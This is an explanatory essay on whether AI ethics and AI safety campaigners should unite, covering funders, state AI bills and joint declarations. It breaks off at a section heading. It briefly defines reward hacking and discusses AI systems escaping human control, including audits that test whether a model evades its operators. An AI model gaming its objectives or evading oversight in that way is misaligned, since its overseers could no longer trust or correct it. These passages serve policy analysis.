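# Should AI ethics and AI safety advocates form a single coalition?

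## What the two camps are and what a coalition could be

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and campaigners who study AI's effects on society and press governments to regulate the companies that build it. People in AI ethics work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few corporations. People in AI safety try to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of control as AI systems grow more capable. The two communities often want the same companies regulated, but for several years they have disagreed, both with each other and internally, about whether to campaign as one movement.

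### The two communities

A standard case in AI ethics is a hiring program that marks down applicants from one ethnic group because it learned from past decisions in which employers did the same. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, also counts deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy use of AI among the field's concerns. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its methods to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. A researcher with that training looks for the cause of a system's bias in the institutions that built it and the history recorded in its data, and asks whose interests the system serves. The remedies tend to be institutional, such as giving affected people a say, assigning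 legal responsibility for harm and giving a regulator the power to step in.

AI safety grew out of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and that nobody could then stop it. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into engineering problems. These include reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing the intended task, and scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check in full. Many in the field came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, and through longtermism, loosely the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. They speak of catastrophic risk, meaning mass deaths or very large damage from AI, and of existential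 risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent end to human control of the future. In Roytburg and Miller's view, safety researchers treat AI as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a typical ethics organisation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*. Ethics researchers publish at two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They circulate much of their newest work as preprints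 and blog posts. Some safety researchers are at universities or nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, and others are at the companies that build the most capable models. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference that draws both communities.

The camps also have different funders. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* lists misuse, accidents and loss of control as the dangers to reduce. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's public grants in this area at about $400 million for 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. The nearest counterpart on the ethics side is Humanity AI, for which ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025. The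 MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its priorities as democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The pledge averages $100 million a year and covers more than AI ethics. The same foundations also make other grants, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 shows the kind of law that ethics advocates want. It covered automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place in education. Companies that built or used these systems would have had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and those that used them would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact. Legislators removed all of these duties in May 2026, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group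 that campaigns for such rules. They kept mainly a duty to tell people about automated decisions, with limited rights to correct wrong data and obtain a human review. The 2024 act never took effect; its replacement starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

On the safety side, the obvious example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Some funders would go much further. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances one of the field's older grant programmes.

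The two laws apply to different parties. An employer that buys software to screen applicants would have had duties under the Colorado act but has none under SB 53, which applies to a handful of firms. So it is only roughly right to say that the camps want to regulate "the same companies."

### Why two camps are too few

Many people belong to both communities or to neither. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the two-camp picture a stereotype and say they describe it only because people act on it. They argue that the names "ethics" and "safety" don't separate the camps, since a person whom the police wrongly arrest because of a biased system has a safety problem, and longtermism is a position in ethics. They also object to "near-term" and "long-term", because bias will not go away soon and loss of control may not be far off.

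Their main argument is that people disagree about AI on many questions, and a person's view on one need not predict their view on another. These questions include whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether those companies profit from talk of extinction. Someone may think both that a few corporations already hold too much power and that their future systems could escape control, and neither stereotype fits that person. The stereotypes also leave out security professionals, open-source developers, people outside the rich countries, and the accelerationists, who want AI built faster. Häggström treats accelerationism as a third pole and argues that the tension between ethics and safety makes little sense without it.

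Political loyalties may also divide the two camps. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Aaronson described AI ethics people as almost all on the left and people who work on aligning AI with human goals as often centrists or libertarians, though he said he was oversimplifying radically. Bristow and colleagues answer that the question of uncontrollable AI has people from the left and the right on both sides.

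They do find real differences between the camps, the deepest being over how likely people are to lose control of AI. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that people cannot control, while ethics researchers consider this chance negligible or nonexistent in the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in values. Safety work leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work leans towards protecting those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

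Publication records support both halves of this. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary and found that 83% of the co-authorship links between researchers stayed within one community. Yet among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both. That count is generous, since a few words from the other field are enough to make an author "mixed", and only about a tenth of the papers combined the two. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers, most of them recruited through the joint conference. It sorted them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work because a choice between safety and ethics would have left some out. The two-camp picture therefore describes fairly well who works with whom, but it is a poor guide to what any one person believes. It also means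 that no body could sign an agreement on behalf of "AI ethics" or "AI safety". A coalition would consist of particular organisations, and others in the same camp could refuse to join.

The ill feeling between the camps is nonetheless real, and most of it dates from 2020 to 2023. Late in 2020 Google forced out Gebru, who had warned that AI can spread racism (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). Ethics researchers complained that companies that had punished such warnings were now investing in AI safety's concerns. In November 2022 Gebru accused effective altruists of steering AI research into a race to build harmful systems (Gebru, 2022, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*). That same month Aaronson told students that the two communities "despise each other". The quarrel intensified in March 2023, when an open letter called for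 a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and ethics scholars replied that it focused on speculative risks. Häggström, whose own work is mostly in safety, expected equal hostility from both sides but found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics. The linguist Emily Bender, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, rejected the word "schism" because it implies that the camps were once a whole. If Bender is right, a coalition would have to be built from scratch.

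### Five ways to join forces

People who say that the camps should work together may have very different arrangements in mind. From the loosest to the tightest:

1. Mutual restraint means that each camp pursues its own agenda and stops disparaging the other's in public. Nobody has to support anything new. For many safety researchers this would meet most of the complaint, since by Häggström's account they hardly ever object to the work that ethicists do, only to the demand that talk of AI safety should stop.
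2. In a single-issue alliance, groups back one bill or sign one letter together and otherwise keep separate agendas. Bristow and colleagues give as examples open letters that sought to bring general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act, to restrict non-consensual deepfakes and to give legal protection to independent researchers who test AI models.
3. An omnibus bill combines the demands of several groups in one text, for example rules for frontier models with protections for workers and against discrimination. Each partner now has to defend clauses it would not have written, and legislators can strike out one partner's clauses and pass the rest.
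4. A standing coalition has a shared platform and outlasts any one bill. This is what "single coalition" means in the dispute. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a political case for reconciling the camps, on the ground that all the main harms are cases of power concentrating in and through AI.
5. In a merger, organisations give up their separate existence and put staff, money and leadership under one roof. Aaronson's wish for one scientific field that takes in every worry about AI, from the most immediate to the most speculative, is an academic relative of this idea. A single field of research would still leave its members free to lobby for different laws.

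Someone can want one of these and reject another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for joint work on problems that both fields share, such as the opacity of AI systems, as part of "critical bridging", one of four ways they think the fields can deal with each other. They do not recommend merging the two communities. They write that a merger might not be feasible, because the communities have different priorities and sources of funding, and might not be desirable, because separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken. They are writing about research, but a campaigner can reason the same way and support a joint letter on whistleblower protection while rejecting a common platform.

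### How a state bill passes, and who goes on record

Much of the evidence on whether the camps can work together comes from bills in state legislatures, especially California's. A bill starts in one of the legislature's two chambers and goes to one or more committees, which hold a hearing, often amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. The whole chamber then votes on it, in what is called a floor vote. The second chamber repeats these steps, and if it changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. In California and New York, a two-thirds majority in each chamber can override a veto, but California's legislature has not done so for more than forty years, which gives its governor great power over the final text.

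Before a hearing on a bill in California, committee staff write an analysis of the bill and list the organisations that have registered support or opposition. To be listed, an organisation has to send a letter. *Position Letters*, the rules of one California Assembly committee, requires a signature from someone with authority to speak for the organisation and sets a deadline of five business days before the hearing. Few supporters get to explain their position at the hearing. In one hearing that the news organisation CalMatters transcribed, the chair allowed each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each, and let everyone else give little more than a name and an affiliation.

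Registered support is good evidence that an organisation backed a particular text at a particular time, but weaker evidence of anything else. Each supporter is listed on one line without a reason, whether it worked on the bill for a year or sent a one-page letter. Some groups are missing because their support was conditional, and one California Senate committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters* excludes conditional positions from the analysis. The California Senate Human Services Committee requires a new letter whenever a bill changes substantially. Under rules like these, a group that is missing from a later list may have changed its mind or may not have written again. The letters would often settle the matter, but the public cannot browse them. Staff provide them on request, one bill at a time, according to CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* (2026), and by May 2026 two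 bills to put them online appeared to have failed.

### What the dispute turns on

Some of the disagreement is about values. Two people may agree on every fact about AI and still rank a fair hiring rule and a frontier-model rule differently, because one gives priority to those worst off today and the other counts future generations equally. But most arguments for and against a coalition rest on claims that evidence could support or undermine:

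- Does public concern about catastrophe draw attention and money away from present harms? Häggström points out that it must if the supply is fixed, and that it need not if alarm about one danger makes people take AI more seriously in general.
- How far do the camps want compatible laws, as opposed to different laws for an overlapping set of companies?
- When civil-rights groups and trade unions join a safety bill, do they win over legislators or a governor who would otherwise have said no?
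- Do the provisions on catastrophic risk survive once allies add their own demands, or does the campaign suffer dilution, the loss of that content or emphasis?
- Do conservative politicians and voters who might back rules for frontier models turn away when the same campaign also asks for rules against discrimination?

Bristow and colleagues place the probability of catastrophe near the root of the conflict. That probability determines how much either camp should be willing to give up for the other's help, and the number of votes or supporters has no bearing on it.

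## The case for a single coalition

Advocates of a single coalition think that the two camps can campaign together without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Gideon Futerman made this case in his 2023 essay *We are fighting a shared battle*. He grants that the camps disagree about the technology. Many people in AI ethics regard today's systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that recombine the text they learned from without understanding it. Many in AI safety think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, may be close. Futerman argues that it makes little political difference who is right, because either way a few companies decide how much risk everyone else has to bear.

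He wanted a broad alliance to slow AI research and curb the companies' power. Its tools would include competition law, liability for what AI models produce, control over computing power and support for copyright suits. He wasn't asking for a merger. In reply to a reader, he described people working together much more than they were, but "not everyone, not all the time, not on everything". Four arguments for such an alliance recur in his essay and in later writing by others.

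### The same opponent

Futerman's first argument has three premises. A handful of companies cause both the present harms and the risk of catastrophe, because they race to release systems that nobody outside controls. The same companies resist rules against either. Campaigners who face a much richer opponent do better together than apart. Futerman writes that "if the problem is power, then we ought to fight it with power," and concludes that the ethics and safety camps should join forces, whatever they think about extinction.

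The journalist Garrison Lovely came to a similar view through reporting. For *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story in the socialist magazine Jacobin, he talked or wrote to three dozen people, among them the ethics researchers Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and the safety pioneer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He concluded that their camps' public quarrel hid a more important divide, between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human, which he summed up as "capitalism versus humanity." In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, he blames competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability both for a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and for a future system that escapes human control. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), highlights the one claim that Lovely thinks everyone can accept, that a tiny group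 with enormous resources is trying to make the rest of us obsolete.

The premise about resistance is sound, at least for safety rules with penalties. Much of the industry opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* reports that the companies especially did not want to be liable for harm. Sneha Revanur, whose youth organisation Encode helped sponsor the bill, told Lovely that "we're all up against these power-seeking AI companies".

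It is less clear that the two camps share an opponent. Only AI ethics advocates target employers and landlords who use biased programs, and some safety advocates work for the AI companies that are supposed to be the common opponent. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article on whether the field should seek a mass following, cites a comparison by the safety researcher Daniel Filan. He said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong. An ethics campaigner who sees the safety movement this way has a reason to keep a distance from it.

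A coalition against AI companies may also have to contend with governments. Futerman pointed to solar geoengineering, which campaigners held back for a decade with less money and influence than AI campaigners could gather. A reader replied that the United States and China regard AI as vital to national security, while governments had not regarded his examples that way. Lovely faced a related objection, that the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalists. He replied that he was describing the present, when the leading AI developers are all corporations. That description is fair, but if states would push the technology just as hard, a coalition against a few companies would remove only part of the danger.

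Another reader of Futerman's essay made the reply that does it the most damage. It is easier to follow in symbols. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *C* the harm a catastrophe would do, *H* all the other harms of AI, and *B* its benefits. There is reason to oppose the companies' whole enterprise if

*pC* + *H* > *B*.

A safety advocate who puts *p* at a few per cent hardly needs to estimate *H*, because *C* is so large. Someone who thinks *p* is close to zero has to judge whether *H* alone is greater than *B*, and showing that some harms are serious is not enough to establish that. As the reader pointed out, wind farms harm wildlife, but this does not make them bad overall.

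Futerman answered that even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if, say, an army connected it to nuclear command. The reader thought this called for a rule about nuclear command, a far narrower demand than stopping the companies. Futerman then said he was addressing people who already consider the current path too dangerous, for whatever reason. With that restriction the argument holds, but it no longer applies to anyone who thinks AI's present harms deserve strict laws but are outweighed by its benefits.

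That view may be uncommon in AI ethics. Futerman observed that in practice the ethics camp is more hostile to AI development than the safety camp, the opposite of what one would expect from the inequality. So a coalition may lose few members because of the reply, but the reply does limit what the coalition can demand. People with any value of *p* can support "make the companies pay for the harm they do", but only those for whom the left-hand side is larger can support "stop the companies".

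A common opponent is a good reason to block something together but a weaker reason to write a programme together, so on its own it supports only a single-issue alliance. The clearest example is the fight over preemption, a federal rule that would override state laws on AI. In *The Flood*, the commentator Anton Leicht calls the alliance against a moratorium on state AI laws "almost impossibly broad" and describes it as very good at mobilising against things. Its members did not have to agree on what the states should do with the powers they kept.

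### The same instruments

Ethics and safety advocates both need to know what AI companies are building. They also need independent audits, legal protection for employees who report problems, and courts that make companies pay when things go wrong. If one set of laws could provide all this, it would be wasteful to campaign for two. The camps could then support the same laws even if they disagree about what the audits will find.

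The best evidence for this argument comes from people who disagree about how fast AI will change the world. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and then far outstrips people, predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. In November 2025 the two teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Without changing their forecasts, they agreed that the law should require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should examine the models during training and at the end of it. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal "safe harbours" for outside researchers who test AI systems.

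This doesn't prove that the ethics and safety camps want the same laws. The list omits liability. Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptics about superintelligence, which doesn't make them representatives of campaigners against discrimination or workplace surveillance. The joint essay also calls the spread of AI through the economy generally good, a claim that a union fighting automation might refuse to endorse.

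Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for common ground by comparing 1,770 papers from AI ethics with 1,780 from AI safety. They found that both fields write a good deal about transparency, reproducibility, and inadequate governance. But ethics papers also deal with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers deal with what more capable systems might do. Because the comparison rests on titles and abstracts, it can show that researchers in both fields care about transparency, but not whether they want the same facts disclosed.

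One of Futerman's readers raised this difficulty, writing that evaluators from both camps would agree that evaluations are important but disagree strongly about which ones to carry out. Another reader saw no problem, because each side could run its own. That works for research, but a law has to specify who must commission an audit and what the auditor looks for. An auditor checking a hiring program for discrimination compares how often it recommends applicants from different groups, usually using the employer's records. An auditor checking a frontier model for catastrophic risk tests whether it can help a user make a pathogen or will evade its operators' control, and needs access to the developer's systems. A law that requires one of these "independent audits" may do nothing to bring about the other.

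The gap is wider on liability. SB 1047 would have made a developer liable for a disaster that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage if the developer's safeguards fell short of good practice. It would not have helped someone whom a program wrongly rejected for a job. Colorado's original AI Act covered that case but had no provisions on loss of control.

Whistleblower protection is the easiest policy for both camps to share. A clause that forbids companies to punish employees for reporting danger can cover both biased products and uncontrollable ones, provided the legislature does not restrict it to catastrophic risk. Safe harbours for researchers are similar. The camps can back the same text on either policy for different reasons, which philosophers of law call an incompletely theorized agreement. But such an agreement ends when the bill passes, so this argument also supports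 only a single-issue alliance. Advocates of a standing coalition have to say what each camp would do for the other on bills where their interests differ.

### Members, votes and money

Supporters of a single coalition can argue that each camp has what the other lacks. AI safety has wealthy donors and technical experts but little grassroots support. AI ethics has allies in trade unions, civil-rights organisations and consumer groups, which have members and long experience of lobbying. Legislators respond to votes as well as expertise, so together the two camps could win laws that neither could win alone.

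AI safety has too few supporters. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. When activists marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all of them white and most of them men. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. The safety group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that got 1.8 million views, but an audience is still far from a membership that politicians have to fear.

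Alex McCoy, who was in charge of building a left-wing coalition at the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw crowds. In his view, these problems arise because a few unaccountable investors and executives have too much power, which is what safety advocates have worried about all along. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to the public, says openly that this risk remains his main concern. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he said.

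Safety groups mainly lack members and money they can spend on elections, and unions have both. Leading the Future, a network of political committees financed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Coefficient Giving alone granted much more than that in 2025 for work on AI risk. But Leading the Future exists to influence elections, while a charity such as the Future of Life Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, may not endorse candidates.

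Trading support is the only one of the four arguments that gives groups a reason to cooperate beyond a single bill. Suppose a teachers' union supports a frontier-model bill this year in return for a safety group's help with a workplace surveillance bill next year. The union risks the safety group losing interest once its own bill passes. A standing coalition with a shared platform gives the union some assurance that the help will come. If two groups support the same bill without such an exchange, each can write its own letter of support without working with the other.

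Campaigners came closest to a shared platform with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to New Orleans in January 2026, including union representatives, church leaders, progressive organisers and conservative commentators. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the institute deliberately invited no one from the AI industry. The resulting 33 principles would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it, and would require off-switches for powerful systems. The declaration also opposes AI monopolies and calls for the gains from AI to be shared broadly. It would make developers liable for defects and forbid companies to exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots.

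The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen endorsed it, as did safety groups including ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode. (The AFL-CIO itself, the main federation of American unions, did not.) Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, helped draft it and told Nguyen that her union and the Future of Life Institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She joined because of the argument about votes. She thought her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but a group that also included other unions, religious organisations and some conservatives would make them nervous.

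Safety groups have changed their message as well. When the institute announced the declaration, its president, Anthony Aguirre, said companies had harmed children, would soon destroy jobs and were concentrating power in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". He did not mention extinction, though he accused the companies of a "reckless race-to-replace humans". The announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), also describes an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states.

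It is harder to tell how far ethics and labour figures have moved towards the safety camp's view of catastrophe. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the industry, signed the declaration, which includes a ban on superintelligence. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn that AI might destroy humanity, she called such alarm a distraction from more pressing threats, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She may have changed her mind, but she also said then that the biggest risk was the corporations that control AI, and the declaration's opposition to concentrated power fits that view. Weingarten's words are also ambiguous. In April 2026 she asked Congress to ensure that "the human being is in charge of society", and not a robot or a chatbot,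 as Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported. She was speaking among union leaders about work, and may have been thinking more of employers than of runaway machines.

None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination, although they cover privacy, children, faith communities and the legal status of AI. DAIR, the research institute Data & Society and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights are not among the organisations that endorsed it. The platform was broad enough for both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, but it omitted the demand for which AI ethics is best known. Keeping conservatives on board would be an obvious reason for the omission, but whether that was the drafters' reason is unknown.

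That demand does appear in a letter to Congress that unions and research groups organised the same spring. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) warns that AI at work may expose people to discrimination and surveillance, and asks for federal rules that leave states free to go further. Data & Society and the Leadership Conference signed, as did three safety groups: Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and, after the letter had gone to Congress, the Future of Life Institute. The letter asks for nothing on catastrophic risk, so the safety groups were supporting other people's demands, as they should if the argument about members and votes is right.

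Seven organisations, including the teachers' union, Public Citizen and Encode, are on both lists. They look like the beginnings of a coalition, but they have put their shared aims into two documents with different signatories, and signing a document takes little effort. The argument needs evidence of greater commitment, such as a union using its influence with a governor on a frontier-model bill.

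McCoy's organisation shows how hard it is to turn a joint text into a joint organisation. Humans First, which grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, brought Trump supporters and left-wing organisers together in a New York church hall in March 2026. A month later it relaunched as a group of grassroots conservatives under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran. Kremer liked the original idea in theory but thought it could not work because left and right "operate in completely different ways" (Washington Examiner, *From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). The split was between left and right, so it is weak evidence about whether a safety group and a civil-rights group could belong to one organisation. Still, a shared wish to see AI regulated did not keep the two sides together for two months.

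### The price of quarrelling in public

Futerman gave a more immediate reason for the camps to stop fighting in public. Legislators and journalists have little time to judge technical disputes. If they see the people who warn about AI contradicting and insulting each other, they may decide that nobody knows anything and that it is safe to wait, which suits the AI companies.

Some of the press reacted in roughly this way. In a June 2023 Fortune column, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, Meyer called the belief in an existential threat an extreme position and said it was competing with at least two others. A reader could easily have concluded that the sensible view lay elsewhere. This is only one column, though, and evidence that a legislator voted against a bill because the camps were quarrelling would be much stronger.

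The companies' allies don't seem to depend on the quarrel between the two camps. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that named both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. Futerman had already noticed that enthusiasts for faster AI treated the two camps as versions of the same thing. People who dismiss both camps for wanting to slow AI down would presumably still do so if the camps got along.

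Legislators are better off knowing when one camp thinks the other is badly wrong about what AI can do. One of Futerman's readers feared that members of a large coalition would keep quiet about ideas their allies found strange. Another replied that allies also bring knowledge that a group lacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that confrontation can bring out what each field counts as evidence, but that personal attacks drive away newcomers and people with mixed views. Mutual restraint is enough to stop those attacks, and it doesn't require the camps to sign even a joint letter.

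*The current AI strategic landscape*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this position. It argues that a united front has become possible because ethicists increasingly share safety concerns and safety advocates now take social problems seriously. It compares the contest over AI to the one over climate change, with the public and the experts on one side and corporations and governments on the other. Yet it recommends "supportive non-coordination", in which everyone works honestly on what they believe in. The author, a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions, wants conservatives in the movement but doesn't want to pretend to be one, or to make them pretend to be leftists.

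## Why many ethics scholars object

Some of the best-known people in AI ethics want no alliance with AI safety at all. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, hosted Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, on their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (May 2026). Maréchal complained that "way too many people in DC" had fallen for the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. As she described it, progressives think the technology industry is awful and effective altruists are fighting part of it, so the two groups ought to be friends. Bender answered that neither side of that fight represents most people on the planet.

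These critics reject Futerman's argument that the two groups have a common opponent, because they regard AI safety advocates as part of the problem. Their objections concern what AI can do, whom the safety advocates' warnings help, who funds those warnings, and what the people who issue them believe. A good answer to one objection may not answer the others.

### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel reached its height over *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023 and signed by more than 30,000 people. The institute asked every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The labs and independent experts would use the pause to write safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.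 The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

The institute supported its claim that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity" by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The same footnote cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The four had warned against the rush to ever larger language models because they worried about concentrated power, the reproduction of prejudice and the energy the models use. They had not argued that AI would become too powerful.

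Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March. They agreed with several of the recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They said the institute had ignored three harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading prejudice and damaging the supply of reliable information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

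The four called for regulating companies rather than for a pause. They wanted the law to make developers disclose when media are synthetic, publish their training data and model architectures, and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted the people AI already affects most to have a say, including migrants who face automated border controls and artists whose work the companies take.

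The charge of ignoring present harms was partly right, since the institute had offered nothing to the workers who filter a model's output or the people whom a biased system turns down. But it had asked whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and take over even fulfilling jobs, and it had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase its critics quoted with approval. The remedies in the two texts also overlapped a good deal, since both sides wanted watermarks, liability and outside scrutiny. Seven months later the institute published a joint letter with Encode, then called Encode Justice, proposing three American policies against both current and future harms. So a common list of demands was possible even in 2023. Gebru and her co-authors objected mainly to the institute's account of the danger.

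### Lending their names to a fear they think unfounded

An organisation that joins a coalition lends its reputation to the coalition's message, and the critics fear what that could lead to. On the podcast, Bender, Hanna and Maréchal discussed a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted the week before with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Maréchal regretted that a politician so many people respect for his work on labour rights was now vouching for the extinction story. Hanna noted that Sanders had mentioned jobs and data centres only in asides.

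Critics object to this more strongly because they don't think the fear is reasonable. Bender expects that nobody will ever build superintelligence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper that draws on Meredith Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, calls the existential threat a "speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter in a 2025 report by the research group AI Now Institute, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as general as a person's. However, someone could give that answer and still expect other methods to produce AGI.

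Rapid progress since then has not changed Bender's or Hanna's mind. On their podcast they discussed SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The best model solved 2% of the problems in late 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% by spring 2026. Hanna said that such tests don't measure performance at real work, and Bender said that the answers may have been in the training data. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still held that the term refers to no coherent set of technologies. In mid-2026 posts, Bender accused people of "wishcasting" when they point to scientific results from outside their own field that someone has marketed as the work of AI. Gebru seems equally unmoved. According to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), she criticised Sanders in May 2026 for adopting "doomer" views and argued that treating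 AI as godlike or demonic helps companies sell it.

Bender is right that answers in the training data can inflate a test score, but they can't explain a new scientific result that other scientists have checked. A hostile review of Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, benthams' *"The AI Con" Con*, complains that they describe the AI of 2020, which seems fair about what the systems can do. The progress since then weakens one ground for dismissing catastrophic risk, but it does not by itself establish the risk, because a very capable system may not be likely to escape control.

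Other critics, such as AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, say they take long-term risks from highly powerful systems seriously. In the group's 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to superintelligence getting so much of the attention when capable models already need governing. Someone with this view can accept every recent result in AI and still hold most of the objections below.

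Maréchal has heard progressives in Washington say that they should ally with safety advocates and guide them towards caring about discrimination, because the same policies would address both problems. She answered that this is "not possible, because the X-risk thing is made up". Her conclusion doesn't follow, because a law that makes companies test their products for bias protects job applicants just as well if some of its supporters wanted it for a mistaken reason. The mistaken reason matters only if it changes what the law contains or which bills legislators take up first. Hanna claimed that SB 1047 had "foreclosed" other policy on discrimination, labour and copyright. But one bill is weak evidence of such an effect, and Colorado passed its act against algorithmic discrimination in the same year. Experiments on public attention bear on the question more directly.

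### Warnings that sell the product

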